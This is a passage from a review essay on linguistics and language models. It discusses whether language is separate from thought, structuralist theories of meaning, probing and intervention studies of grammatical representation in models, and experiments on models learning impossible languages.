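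The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives language a smaller part in thinking. In *Author's Response*, a reply to critics, he proposes that sentences combine the results of separate mental systems. For example, one system might represent colours and another the layout of a room, and the phrase "left of the blue wall" would combine the two. This proposal can be tested, because if it is right, people who have lost the ability to form sentences should find it hard to combine information in this way. Fedorenko and colleagues say that people with severe aphasia can still combine it.

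They also argue from ambiguity. English speakers can say "old men and women" without making clear whether the women are old, but they know which they mean. If people thought in English, their thoughts would presumably be ambiguous too. A linguist in Chomsky's tradition could reply that the inner structure is unambiguous, either {old, {men and women}} or {{old men} and women}, and that the ambiguity appears only when the speaker puts the words in order. If so, there could still be a language of thought, but it wouldn't be spoken English. A model trained on text would have to recover it from sentences that leave out some of its structure.

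Fedorenko and colleagues' title makes a further claim, that language is mainly for communication. One of their arguments is that languages tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. They measure the distance between each pair of directly related words and add up the results. For "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", seven pairs are one word apart and three are two words apart:

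7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13

With Japanese word order the total is 15. If English put its verbs after their objects but kept prepositions before nouns, the total would be 22. Languages rarely have such a combination, which is good evidence that ease of use has shaped grammar. It doesn't show that people never think in language, because a system well suited to talking might be useful for thinking too.

### Shallow and deep understanding

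If the language areas do not reason, they must do something short of full understanding. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) consider the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have." It seems fine at first but makes no sense, because it compares a number of people with something one person has done. Readers who accept it have recognised the words and the construction without working out what situation the sentence describes.

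Casto and colleagues propose that the brain's language system understands only in this shallow way. It combines the words of a sentence into an approximate meaning, based on how people have used those words and constructions before. This meaning seems fairly abstract, since paraphrases and translations of a sentence produce similar patterns of activity. But the system does not seem to check whether a sentence fits the world, as it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about Sally walking her dog. Casto and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people could hardly learn surprising facts from others if they could represent only what they already believed.

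On their account, deep understanding means building a model of the situation. To build one, the language system has to export information to other systems, which represent people's beliefs, physical objects, places and so on. These systems are not part of language, because people also use them when no words are involved. The language system processes only about a sentence at a time, so following a longer story probably requires exporting information too.

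The best evidence for export to other brain systems concerns beliefs. When people read a passage about what a character thinks, their theory-of-mind network responds, even if nobody asks them a question. It responds much less when a passage calls for a similar inference about a physical representation. It also responds to silent films about people's thoughts. The evidence for other systems is weaker. Some studies found activity in movement areas when people read words like "lick", "pick" and "kick", but researchers disagree about when this happens and whether understanding requires it. Nobody knows whether a detailed description of a face in a novel activates the brain area that recognises faces.

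Casto and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and add that activity in another system would not prove deep understanding, because a reader can try to picture a situation and fail. A more serious problem is that researchers have no agreed behavioural measure of how deeply someone has understood. Without one, nobody can properly test whether people ever understand deeply without export, and the claim that deep understanding requires export risks becoming true by definition.

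Casto and colleagues consider GPT-2 and other early language models the clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding, but they do not say this of all models. Developers can connect a language model to systems for vision or logic, and models trained only on text can develop parts that specialise in language or in other kinds of thinking. Whether a model understands deeply would depend on whether it has anything to export information to.

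### What the separation shows about models

Language can be separate from reasoning and still be mental. Vision is separate from reasoning too, and people still count it as part of the mind. If a model had a counterpart of the human language system, it would have a counterpart of one part of the mind. That part would represent something about what words and sentences mean, so the model would have more than pure form. The separation means only that we can't infer from a model's having language that it has the other parts of a mind.

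The separation of language from thought in the brain also doesn't show that a model has only language. A stroke can damage one area of a brain and spare another, but developers train all of a model's parameters on text that people wrote while reasoning, joking and giving directions. The model may have learned some reasoning from that text. Mahowald and colleagues judged in 2024 that models had nearly mastered the forms of English but were much less reliable at using it. Some of their examples were already old by then, such as GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition. Current models reason far better, so that judgement is out of date, but the distinction between mastering a language's forms and using it still holds. It explains how a system could master grammar before reasoning.

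Mahowald and colleagues speculated that good models would have separate parts for language and reasoning, whether developers built them in or they emerged in training. Human brains show that such a design works, but not that it is the only one that does.

### Language as a public system

Weatherby (2025), in *Language Machines*, develops the ideas of Ferdinand de Saussure, the early twentieth-century Swiss linguist who inspired structuralism, rather than looking for language in the brain. Saussure held that a word gets its value from its relations to the other words in the language. French uses "mouton" for both a sheep and its meat, while English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat. "Sheep" therefore has a different value from "mouton", although both can refer to the same animal.

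Weatherby rejects the assumption that language exists mainly to refer to things. He writes in his book that language is "first generative and only second communicative and referential" (quoted in Farrell, 2025, *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*). He calls language "an internally structured web of signs" and says that models require a theory of meaning that somehow excludes cognition. In his view, their output can contribute to meaning without the machine thinking.

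Word vectors show what it means for relations to be all that counts. Suppose that a tiny network represents "horse" as (1, 0) and "pony" as (0.8, 0.6). One can measure how well they match by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results:

1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8

Rotating the whole space by a quarter turn moves "horse" to (0, 1) and "pony" to (−0.6, 0.8). Every number has changed, but the match is still 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The numbers for "horse" mean nothing alone, and only the word's position relative to others matters. This is close to Saussure's idea of value. Casto and colleagues attribute similar representations to the brain's language system. These shallow representations relate words only to other words and their patterns of use.

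On this view, a model can have language without understanding anything. Weatherby remarks that computers do not understand computation either, but still do it. The comparison works for arithmetic because a machine that reliably produces the right sums is computing them. Critics like Bender and Koller think that language is different because it involves conveying something to someone. Weatherby needs a separate reason to reject that, and he finds it in poetry, where language often draws attention to itself rather than to the world. He still says that a model can write poetry but "only a person can write a poem", because a poem requires an intention.

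Weatherby uses the term "remainder humanism" for the habit of defining what is human as whatever machines cannot yet do. In an interview with Robin Manley, he says that Bender has retreated to the claim that the essence of language is what the speaker intends, and that Chomsky identifies language with cognition. It is fair to warn against changing the definition whenever machines improve. But neither position can be just a reaction to ChatGPT's success, because Chomsky took his long before any machine wrote fluent English, as Weatherby notes, and Bender and Koller published theirs two years before ChatGPT appeared.

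Weatherby also tells Manley that the models have captured language "along its most essential axis", because people cannot distinguish a model's writing from a person's, but he denies that they have captured intelligence. This evidence shows only that the models have captured the public product of language. Weatherby considers that product essential because of how he defines language, so people who define language as a capacity can accept the evidence and reject his conclusion.

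In one of Weatherby's examples, a model described the philosophical book *Dialectic of Enlightenment* accurately but made mistakes about a colleague's book on related themes. It called mathematics "socially constructed", which was not the colleague's view. Weatherby thinks the model repeated what people usually say when those subjects come up together, because many people have written about the famous book and few about the other. One would expect this mistake from a map of public language, but also from a student who hadn't done the reading, so the mistake alone cannot show that no thinking is involved.

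Farrell takes Weatherby's position to imply that language models cannot have goals, because languages have biases but no goals, and the same would be true of a mathematical model of a language. But a language model, unlike a language, produces particular replies, and developers train it further to produce replies that people prefer. Even if language itself has no goals, a machine that uses it might have some, just as people who use language do.

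Weatherby himself raises a deeper difficulty when he asks how far something made by the mind can depart from cognition. People's reasoning has shaped what they write, so even if language is public, a model that captures the relations among words in enough detail may also capture some patterns of reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill made a similar argument about concepts.

### Text, frequency and synthesis

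Borchmann also treats language as public but rejects Saussure's system of signs. He follows Mańczak, for whom the system is only a linguist's description and language itself consists of texts and utterances. On this view, how often people use each element governs language. For example, the Latin verb "ambulare", to walk, wore down irregularly in everyday speech to "aller" in French and "andare" in Italian. As a rarer term for a horse's gait, it changed much less and became "ambler" and "ambiare". Mańczak thought that even the difference between a rule and an exception was one of frequency, and that an error becomes the norm once enough people make it.

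Mańczak also held that a theory's analysis of language has to be confirmed by synthesis. Chemists, for example, know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they can combine the two to make it. Borchmann argues that language models pass this test because they produce coherent text, which Chomsky's grammars never did.

The test supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. Factories make vanillin, the main flavour in vanilla, without orchids. This shows that the flavour does not require an orchid, but not how orchids make it. Similarly, models produce good text, but this does not show how people produce it, or whether a model needs something like thought to do it well.

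Both Weatherby and Borchmann also have to explain how anyone uses the public system on a particular occasion. Mahowald and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the one-word utterance "Water!" It could be a plea from someone in a desert, a hiker's warning about a hidden stream or a diner's order. The word's relations to other words are the same in each case. To know which one the speaker means, a listener has to consider the situation and the speaker's aims. A language model that answers suitably must either do something similar or find enough clues in the surrounding text.

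### Evidence that could decide between them

Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, points out that Weatherby's book does not consider aphasia. Aphasia would be a useful case for Weatherby. When a stroke takes away a woman's English, the English language is unaffected, which fits the idea that it exists outside her head. But she has lost a capacity that was in her brain. So there is both a public language and a mental ability to use it, and the structuralists and the cognitive scientists can both be right about what they study. They still disagree about whether the public language or the mental ability explains the structure of language.

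New sign languages, some of which deaf people created where no shared sign language existed, offer a way to test this. Fedorenko and colleagues note that these languages tend to put the verb last, and that speakers of different languages do the same when asked to describe events with gestures alone. This suggests that at least some structure comes from people's minds rather than from a public system they learned. A fuller test would compare what isolated signers invent with what a community develops over generations. If most of the grammar appeared before there was a community, that would favour the mental capacity as its source, but Weatherby's view would gain support if it appeared only as signers learned from one another.

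The strongest evidence against the separation of language from thought would be a kind of reasoning that reliably activates the brain's language areas and that people with severe aphasia cannot do. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that someone might find one, but say nobody has so far.

Researchers could also try to produce aphasia in a model by finding and disabling the parts of the network that respond more to sentences than to made-up words, then giving the model problems written in symbols. If it lost its grammar but could still solve the problems, its language capacity would be separate from its reasoning, as it is in people. If it lost both abilities, the human division between language and thought would be a poor guide to how that model works.

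## Whether models represent grammar or only word statistics

Everyone in this debate accepts that current models write grammatical English, but they disagree about how the models do it. A model might represent subjects, phrases and plurals internally and use them to choose the next word, or it might rely on many regularities about which words tend to occur near each other. The first explanation must be true for the first step of the argument from structure to be about more than the model's output. Either method could produce the same text, so researchers need tests on which the two explanations predict different results.

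### Why raw probability is a poor test

The obvious test is whether a model gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones. GPT-2, released in 2019, fails this test. In Futrell and Mahowald's example, it gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, which is higher than the probability it gives "The ancient crustaceans expired".

But a model with perfect grammar would also fail if it gave ungrammatical strings any probability, as a useful model must because people make mistakes. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so if "Snails died the old" has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁹, at most 2⁴⁹ strings can be at least that probable. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because nothing limits their length, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than "Snails died the old".

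Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, trace the problem to two influences on a sentence's probability: how likely anyone is to want to convey that message, and how likely they are to get the grammar right. In simplified form:

- P(correct sentence) = P(message) × P(no error)
- P(faulty sentence) = P(message) × P(error) × P(this error rather than another)

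If speakers make an error in one sentence out of 100, and each sentence can go wrong in ten equally likely ways, a particular faulty version is about a thousandth as probable as the correct one. If people also talk about one moon 10,000 times as often as about several moons, a faulty sentence about one moon will still be about ten times as probable as a correct sentence about several. GPT-2 likewise assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge".

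Hu and colleagues then pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from several English test sets and scored them with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3 70B. Even after they corrected the scores for length and word frequency, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Minimal pairs

Researchers avoid this problem by comparing the two sentences of a minimal pair, which convey the same message but differ in one grammatical respect. In the formulas above, P(message) is the same on both lines for such a pair, so any difference in probability comes from the error.

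To test agreement, for example, researchers give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would choose "is". A model also couldn't succeed by counting sequences of up to four words, because "keys to the cabinet are" is five words long. Researchers can rule out counts of longer sequences by adding words between the noun and the verb.

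A model might still favour "is" or "are" because one word is more common than the other, so a careful experiment tests both verbs after both singular and plural subjects. In the results that Futrell and Mahowald present, GPT-2 always gave the correct verb the higher probability after plural subjects, and did so in 79% of cases after singular ones. People manage about 85%. GPT-2 did better when each verb's probability was compared across the two kinds of subject. "Is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one, and "are" was more probable after a plural subject in 95% of cases. This suggests that GPT-2 registered the subject's number even in some cases where it gave the wrong verb the higher probability. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so these figures don't describe current models, but they show how early the ability appeared.

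*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tests 36 models on much rarer patterns: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Three of the tests change a sentence in ways that are fine with "and" but wrong with these expressions. Others check whether a model has learned the meaning. For example, "She can't run a mile, let alone a marathon" implies that a marathon is harder than a mile, so a model that has learned the meaning should give a higher probability to a follow-up sentence that agrees with this than to one that reverses it.

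Minimal pairs now exist for more than a hundred languages, according to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026). Researchers often generate the pairs automatically, but native speakers do not always share the intended judgement. Checking the pairs with speakers is slow and expensive, especially for languages with few available judges. Checking them with a language model would be cheaper, but could favour the same kind of system the pairs are meant to test.

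The linguist Evelina Leivada and her colleagues object to testing models by comparing paired sentences. They argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing the other one in the pair, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. Hu and colleagues reply that the experimenter needs the comparison, to cancel out the effect of a sentence's message on its probability. Their reply explains why the raw probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap, but it does not show that a model distinguishes the two when it sees one sentence at a time.

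A bigger worry is that a model can pass these tests without representing grammar. A program can prefer "These dogs like to jump" to "These dogs likes to jump" without any concept of a grammatical subject, because "dogs like" is more common than "dogs likes". A model that only counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of English minimal pairs, though worse than neural networks. Language models also train on so much text that researchers can't easily rule out that they have seen something close to a test sentence.

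### Training on text that fits two rules

Researchers can rule this out by controlling what a model reads. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers from scratch on 50,000 artificial English sentences. Each verb agreed with both its subject and the most recent noun, so no sentence showed which rule was correct. For example, "my zebra by the yak swims" fits both rules because both nouns are singular. Futrell and Mahowald describe the subjects and verbs in this text as always adjacent, which is not quite right.

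The researchers then gave the models beginnings such as "my zebra by the yaks", where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would score 0%, and one that matched it to the subject would score 100%. Models trained on 120 types of sentence scored close to 100%. They could have done this by always matching the first noun, so the researchers also checked every verb in longer sentences. The first-noun rule gets every verb right in only 33% of those sentences, and the models did substantially better.

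Models trained on the same number of sentences but only 12 sentence types scored about 50%, showing no preference for either rule. To explain the difference, Ahuja and colleagues compared four grammars that could have produced the training text. A good grammar is simple and makes the observed sentences probable. Each grammar's total score below is the sum of its scores for simplicity and fit. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so scores closer to zero are better.

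| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases within phrases | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Verb matches latest noun | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word type can follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the memorised list fits best but is far too long, and the grammar of nested phrases has the best total. With 12 types, the grammar that allows anything has the best total because there is little to explain. The transformers followed the hierarchical rule only where the grammar of nested phrases had the best total. This supports the idea that networks have a soft preference for simple explanations, but it is a correlation, and Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that the networks contain such a grammar.

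In this and four similar experiments, such as turning statements into questions, only models trained to predict every token consistently favoured the hierarchical rule. Models trained only to produce the answer, or to pick it from a list, often did not. Older recurrent networks, which had followed the linear rule in earlier experiments, also formed questions hierarchically when trained to predict the whole text. Transformers trained this way averaged about 75% on English questions, though some training runs reached 100% and others fell well short.

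The researchers also looked for the two rules inside a network by switching off some of its attention mechanisms. Partway through training, one model chose the right word to begin a question in only 30% of the new cases. It scored 100% with one set of mechanisms switched off, and 0%, as the linear rule would, with a different set switched off. Both subnetworks were usually still present at the end of training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find the linear subnetwork.

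So a network can contain a grammatical rule and a shallow shortcut at the same time, and there may be no single answer to which one it has learned. The experiment rules out the possibility that the models copied the correct pattern from their training text, since the text never favoured it. But the models and their language were tiny, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce rather than what happened inside ChatGPT.

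### Reading grammar from a network's activity

Researchers can study what a full-sized model has learned by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a feature from the model's internal vectors. Two studies from 2026 used probes to detect grammaticality in general, one sentence at a time, which also answers part of Leivada's objection.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used about the simplest probe possible. They averaged a model's vectors for grammatical sentences, averaged those for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference:

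θ = (mean of grammatical vectors) − (mean of ungrammatical vectors)

Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions and the means are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), so θ = (2, 1). For a new sentence with the vector (0.5, −0.4), we multiply the matching numbers of θ and the vector and add the products, which gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.6. Because the result is positive, the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical.

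Li and Kim built such probes from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on the 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP. They used 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe beat chance by a clear margin on 13% of the sets for the smallest model and 94% for the largest. In another experiment, the signal appeared at the word where a sentence went wrong, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes", not at the word before. Probes built from one kind of error also worked on others, which would be surprising if a model had only a separate cue for each.

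The probe might have been detecting improbable sentences rather than ungrammatical ones. To check, Li and Kim built new probes from grammatical sentences to which the model assigned low probability and ungrammatical ones to which it assigned high probability. If the probes had relied on probability, they should have failed on new sentences, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than about three percentage points. The probes distinguished grammar less clearly from other qualities, such as plausibility. They sometimes detected differences in these qualities, though far less often than they detected other grammatical errors.

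Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe on ordinary English sentences and damaged copies made by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, such as "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away." The probe detected real grammatical errors better than the model's own probabilities did. It was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as one would expect if it was detecting something closer to grammar.

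They also applied the English-trained probe to other languages without retraining it. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Each figure is the share of cases in which a random acceptable sentence scored higher than a random unacceptable one, so 0.50 is chance.

| Language | Sentence probability | English-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
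| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

A cue tied to particular English words could not carry over to Japanese. But the scores are far from perfect, and probability did slightly better than the probe on Dutch minimal pairs. Probes trained on other languages also transferred less well, perhaps because English dominates the models' training text.

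Katzir argues that the distinction between being grammatical and being likely is "entirely foreign" to language models. Both studies found a signal for grammar that largely differs from probability, which counts against his claim. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. A sentence contains everything needed to work out its grammar, so a powerful enough probe could do the analysis itself. Very simple probes reduce this risk but can't show that the information affects what the model writes.

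### Erasing what a probe finds

To show that a model uses some information, researchers can remove it and see what breaks. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this with BERT, an older model that fills in blanked-out words. They trained a probe to read whether a word was singular or plural, which gave them a direction θ in the network's vector space. They then removed from each vector r the part that lay along that direction:

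r′ = r − (θ·r / θ·θ) θ

Here θ·r means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If θ = (3, 4) and r = (2, 1), then θ·r = 10 and θ·θ = 25, so r′ = (2, 1) − (10/25) × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). Then θ·r′ = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the probe can no longer recover the number. The researchers trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no such probe could recover the number.

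BERT then became much worse at choosing between "goes" and "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". Erasing the direction that encodes number in verbs did no harm at the noun, and erasing the noun's direction had little effect at the verb. The damage therefore came from losing the relevant information rather than from erasure in general.

The researchers also traced how the information moved through the network. Erasing grammatical number at the noun's position mattered only in the first eight layers, and erasing it at the verb's position mattered only after the ninth, so the information must have moved from the noun's position by then. Most of it travelled through other words. Accuracy fell by only about 10 percentage points when the researchers stopped the verb's position from attending directly to the noun over a range of layers, but by up to about 40 when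 they stopped every word from doing so.

Removing an abstract feature changed BERT's choice of verbs, which is strong evidence that it did not rely on word sequence alone. The result also shows how a network's grammar can differ from a textbook's, in which the subject and verb share one feature, number. BERT encoded number separately for nouns and verbs.

Other researchers try to trace a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Millière and Buckner report circuits for agreement and for filler-gap dependencies in language models. "The keys that Mary lost" contains a filler-gap dependency, because "the keys" is the object of "lost" but comes before it, leaving a gap after the verb. English has several constructions with such gaps, including questions like "What did Mary lose?" *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025)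 reports that models handle these constructions with partly shared internal structure. Linguists also group them together, although they look quite different.

### New combinations of known parts

Grammar lets people combine familiar words in ways they have never heard. People who understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", and in 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that any system that stores symbols and combines them by rules must share this ability. In their view, a neural network either fails to guarantee the ability, which makes it a poor model of thought, or guarantees it by implementing such a symbol system, which makes the network merely the hardware.

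Experimenters test for this ability, called compositional generalisation, by leaving some combinations out of the training data. Millière and Buckner distinguish results for words in new roles from results for new structures. Standard transformers learn to handle a word as an object almost perfectly, even if it has appeared only as a subject in training. But in a 2022 study they failed almost completely on new structures. For example, a model trained on phrases like "the cup on the table" could not handle deeper nesting, as in "the cup on the table in the kitchen of the house".

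Researchers disagree about why models fail these tests, which require translating sentences into a logical notation. In 2024, researchers attributed the failure to accidental patterns in that notation, such as a structure always appearing in the same position. When they changed the training data to remove these patterns without changing any meanings, the transformers improved significantly, so at least part of the failure was due to the test. But when people learn a rule, they usually do so despite accidental patterns, so a critic can fairly count the models' sensitivity to them as a weakness.

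In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with a few examples. If "lum" means "jump", "lum tark" means "jump three times" and "pov" means "wave", the learner should work out that "pov tark" means "wave three times". The trained network matched human accuracy on new instructions and made mistakes similar to people's. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations and couldn't handle more repetitions than its training included.

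Whether this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on whether the network is compared with an ideal symbol system or with people. It lacks the guaranteed mastery of an ideal symbol system, but so did the people in the experiment. Some evidence from inside models favours the second half of the dilemma. One study found that language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing by adding the same marker vector to both. Given "Anna has a cat and Ben has a dog", this scheme would mark "Anna" and "cat" alike. The markers do a job that symbols do in a conventional program, though nobody built them into the models.

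If models do implement something like a symbol system, that would be a problem for the view that neural networks are an alternative to symbols. But it would help the argument from structure, whose first step requires only that the structure be present in the model and guide its output.

### Asking models about grammar

In a 2025 paper, Elliot Murphy, Leivada and colleagues argue that ChatGPT does not represent fundamental principles of linguistic structure. They grant that models capture statistical regularities in text, but say they "do not infer grammar the way humans do". Much of the evidence that their critics discuss comes from asking models questions about language. Lupyan dismissed one such request, to draw a syntactic tree, as no test of language use.

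Futrell and Mahowald single out another prompt, though they admit that others are less fanciful. In it, "glart" can refer to a group of alien creatures or to the action of pleasing, and the task is to decide whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. One approach is to compare it with "Dogs cats chase fear mice", which means that dogs which cats chase are afraid of mice. On that pattern the fourth word should be the plural verb "glart", so the string is ungrammatical. But Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure how to answer, because the prompt doesn't specify whether the verb "glart" takes an object, or whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. When they tried the prompt on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, the model gave the answer that Murphy and his co-authors intended, and added that the answer might change if the verb's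 subject and object were reversed.

Lupyan also reports that ChatGPT-4 was better than people at judging whether sentences were grammatical. In an informal test, he asked people and GPT-5 to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. One example he gives is "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins." Readers rated the two sets about equally meaningless and could not reliably tell which sentences GPT-5 had written.

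So the failures do not show much about models in general, and newer models have overcome at least some of them. Hu and colleagues add a reason to doubt that such failures show a lack of grammatical knowledge. A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could know as much grammar as another model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

The successes are also limited evidence. Claude may have answered well because its training data included a lot of linguistics, and Futrell and Mahowald accept that a model may use quite different mechanisms to discuss grammar than to write ordinary sentences. Murphy and his co-authors could be right that models do not infer grammar as people do, but prompts of this kind are a poor way to show it.

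### Tests designed for people

Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, object to a wider range of tests. They argue that linguists designed these tests to reveal human competence, and that models neither acquire language as humans do nor have competence in the human sense. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but by different means. The tests can therefore measure how a model performs, but linguists shouldn't draw the conclusions about competence that they would draw from a person's answers.

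The same score on a grammar test can mean different things for a child and a model. A six-year-old has not memorised trillions of words, so a child's correct answer to a new sentence is good evidence that the child has learned a rule. When a model answers correctly, memorisation and shallow cues are serious alternative explanations, and a minimal pair alone may not rule them out.

But the objection has less force against experiments that examine a model's mechanism. Lasri and colleagues changed part of BERT's network and observed the effect, so they did not need to assume that BERT learned English as a child does. Millière, in *Language Models as Models of Language*, also thinks it premature to dismiss language models because of the distinction between competence and performance, given what researchers can learn by controlling a model's training and intervening on its internal activity. If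 "competence" just means the knowledge or ability behind a system's performance, a model can have some of it without having the human kind.

### What would settle the question

The evidence rules out the simplest statistical explanation, that models only track which words follow which. Researchers have not yet shown how much of a current model's grammar depends on abstract structure and how much on shortcuts. Most of the interventions concern a few English patterns, and the 2026 probes covered open models of at most 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers usually can't examine the internal activity of the leading commercial models.

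A model's mistakes offer a good test of whether it represents grammar. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether its internal activity represents the subject as plural when it writes "are". If it does, researchers could change only that feature to singular. If the model then wrote "is", they would have shown that it relied on a representation of number and that the representation was wrong.

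Researchers could try the same approach on whole phrases. They would look for a signal that marks "the keys to the cabinet" as a unit, predict which later words should change if it is altered, and then alter it. They would need to test this with invented words, with deeper nesting than the training data contained, and in languages whose grammar is very different from English. If the predictions held, the model would have the structure that the first step of the argument requires. If altering such signals made no difference, and a list of short word sequences predicted both the model's successes and its errors, the statistical explanation would be better.

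## Whether models learn and process language as people do

A model could represent grammar and still have learned it in a way that no person could. This matters a great deal to linguists in Chomsky's tradition, who define language as a human faculty, and to anyone who hopes to learn about the human mind by studying models. It matters less to Lupyan, who judges models by how they use language. It also matters less to critics who say that models produce form without meaning, because they would object even to a learner that acquired form exactly as children do.

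Resnik uses a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr to separate the issues. One can describe a system by the problem it solves, by the steps and representations it uses, or by the physical machinery that carries out those steps. Chips and brains differ physically, so the dispute is mainly about the steps and about the inductive biases a learner brings to the problem.

### Languages that nobody speaks

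Chomsky and his colleagues have said that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by rewriting English according to strange rules and training small GPT-2 models from scratch on the results. Their text came from BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to resemble the English available to a child. They made three families of languages:

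- **Shuffled languages** change the order of the tokens in each sentence. One does so at random. Another has a fixed order for each sentence length, so that all ten-token sentences get the same scrambling. Others shuffle only within small windows.
- **Reversed languages** run backwards, either throughout the sentence or from a marker at a random position.
- **Counting languages** strip the ending from a verb and put a marker for singular (S) or plural (P) four words or four tokens later. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

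Each family had a control version close to ordinary English. In the control for the counting languages, the marker came immediately after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

The researchers measured learning by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For a text whose tokens receive the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is √16 = 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had spread its probability equally over four tokens at each step.

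The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the shuffles that depended on sentence length. Shuffles within small windows were easier than those within large ones. The reversed languages came much closer to their control. Kallini and colleagues called the differences among the counting languages "quite minimal".

They therefore measured how much probability each model assigned to the marker in its correct place. The probability was highest when the marker immediately followed the verb, lower when it came four tokens later, and generally lowest when it came four words later. GPT-2 had learned the counting rules, but not as well as the more natural rule.

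Kallini and colleagues explain the pattern by information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. A model that predicts each token from the preceding ones seems to learn language with this property more easily. People may share this bias because they have to process speech as it arrives.

### One result, two descriptions

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) say that Kallini and colleagues found two impossible languages that were harder to learn than English and several that were almost as easy. The random shuffle was hard because it had no word order to learn, and the length-based shuffle because it amounted to a different arbitrary language for each sentence length. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the original study, reply that every impossible language was harder than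 English.

Futrell and Mahowald discuss the direction of the differences, while Bowers and Mitchell discuss their size. The word "minimal" supports Bowers and Mitchell on size, although the counting rule did make a difference, since the models predicted the displaced markers less strongly. Bolhuis and colleagues say the structured languages produced minimal or no differences "between LLMs and human learners", but the experiment had no human learners.

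Bowers and Mitchell also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learning algorithm that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. GPT-2's difficulty with some languages is therefore expected, but the theorems can't be used to predict which languages will be difficult. A model would be more humanlike if it had difficulty with the same languages that people do.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, has a more damaging objection. The counting language differs from its control in two ways, because its marker follows a counting rule and is also farther from the verb. Human languages have many relations between distant words, but these depend on phrases rather than on counting. Hunter suggests comparing two rules that both separate the marker from the verb:

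- Four words after the verb: "He clean the bookshelf with glee S"
- At the end of the object: "He clean the bookshelf S with glee"

A learner with a human bias should find the rule about the object easier to learn. The original experiment shows that GPT-2 has a bias toward short distances, but not that it has a bias toward phrases over counting. Ahuja and colleagues' artificial sentences provide better evidence of a bias toward phrases, though the rival rule in that study matched a verb to the nearest noun and involved no counting.

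### Other languages and larger models

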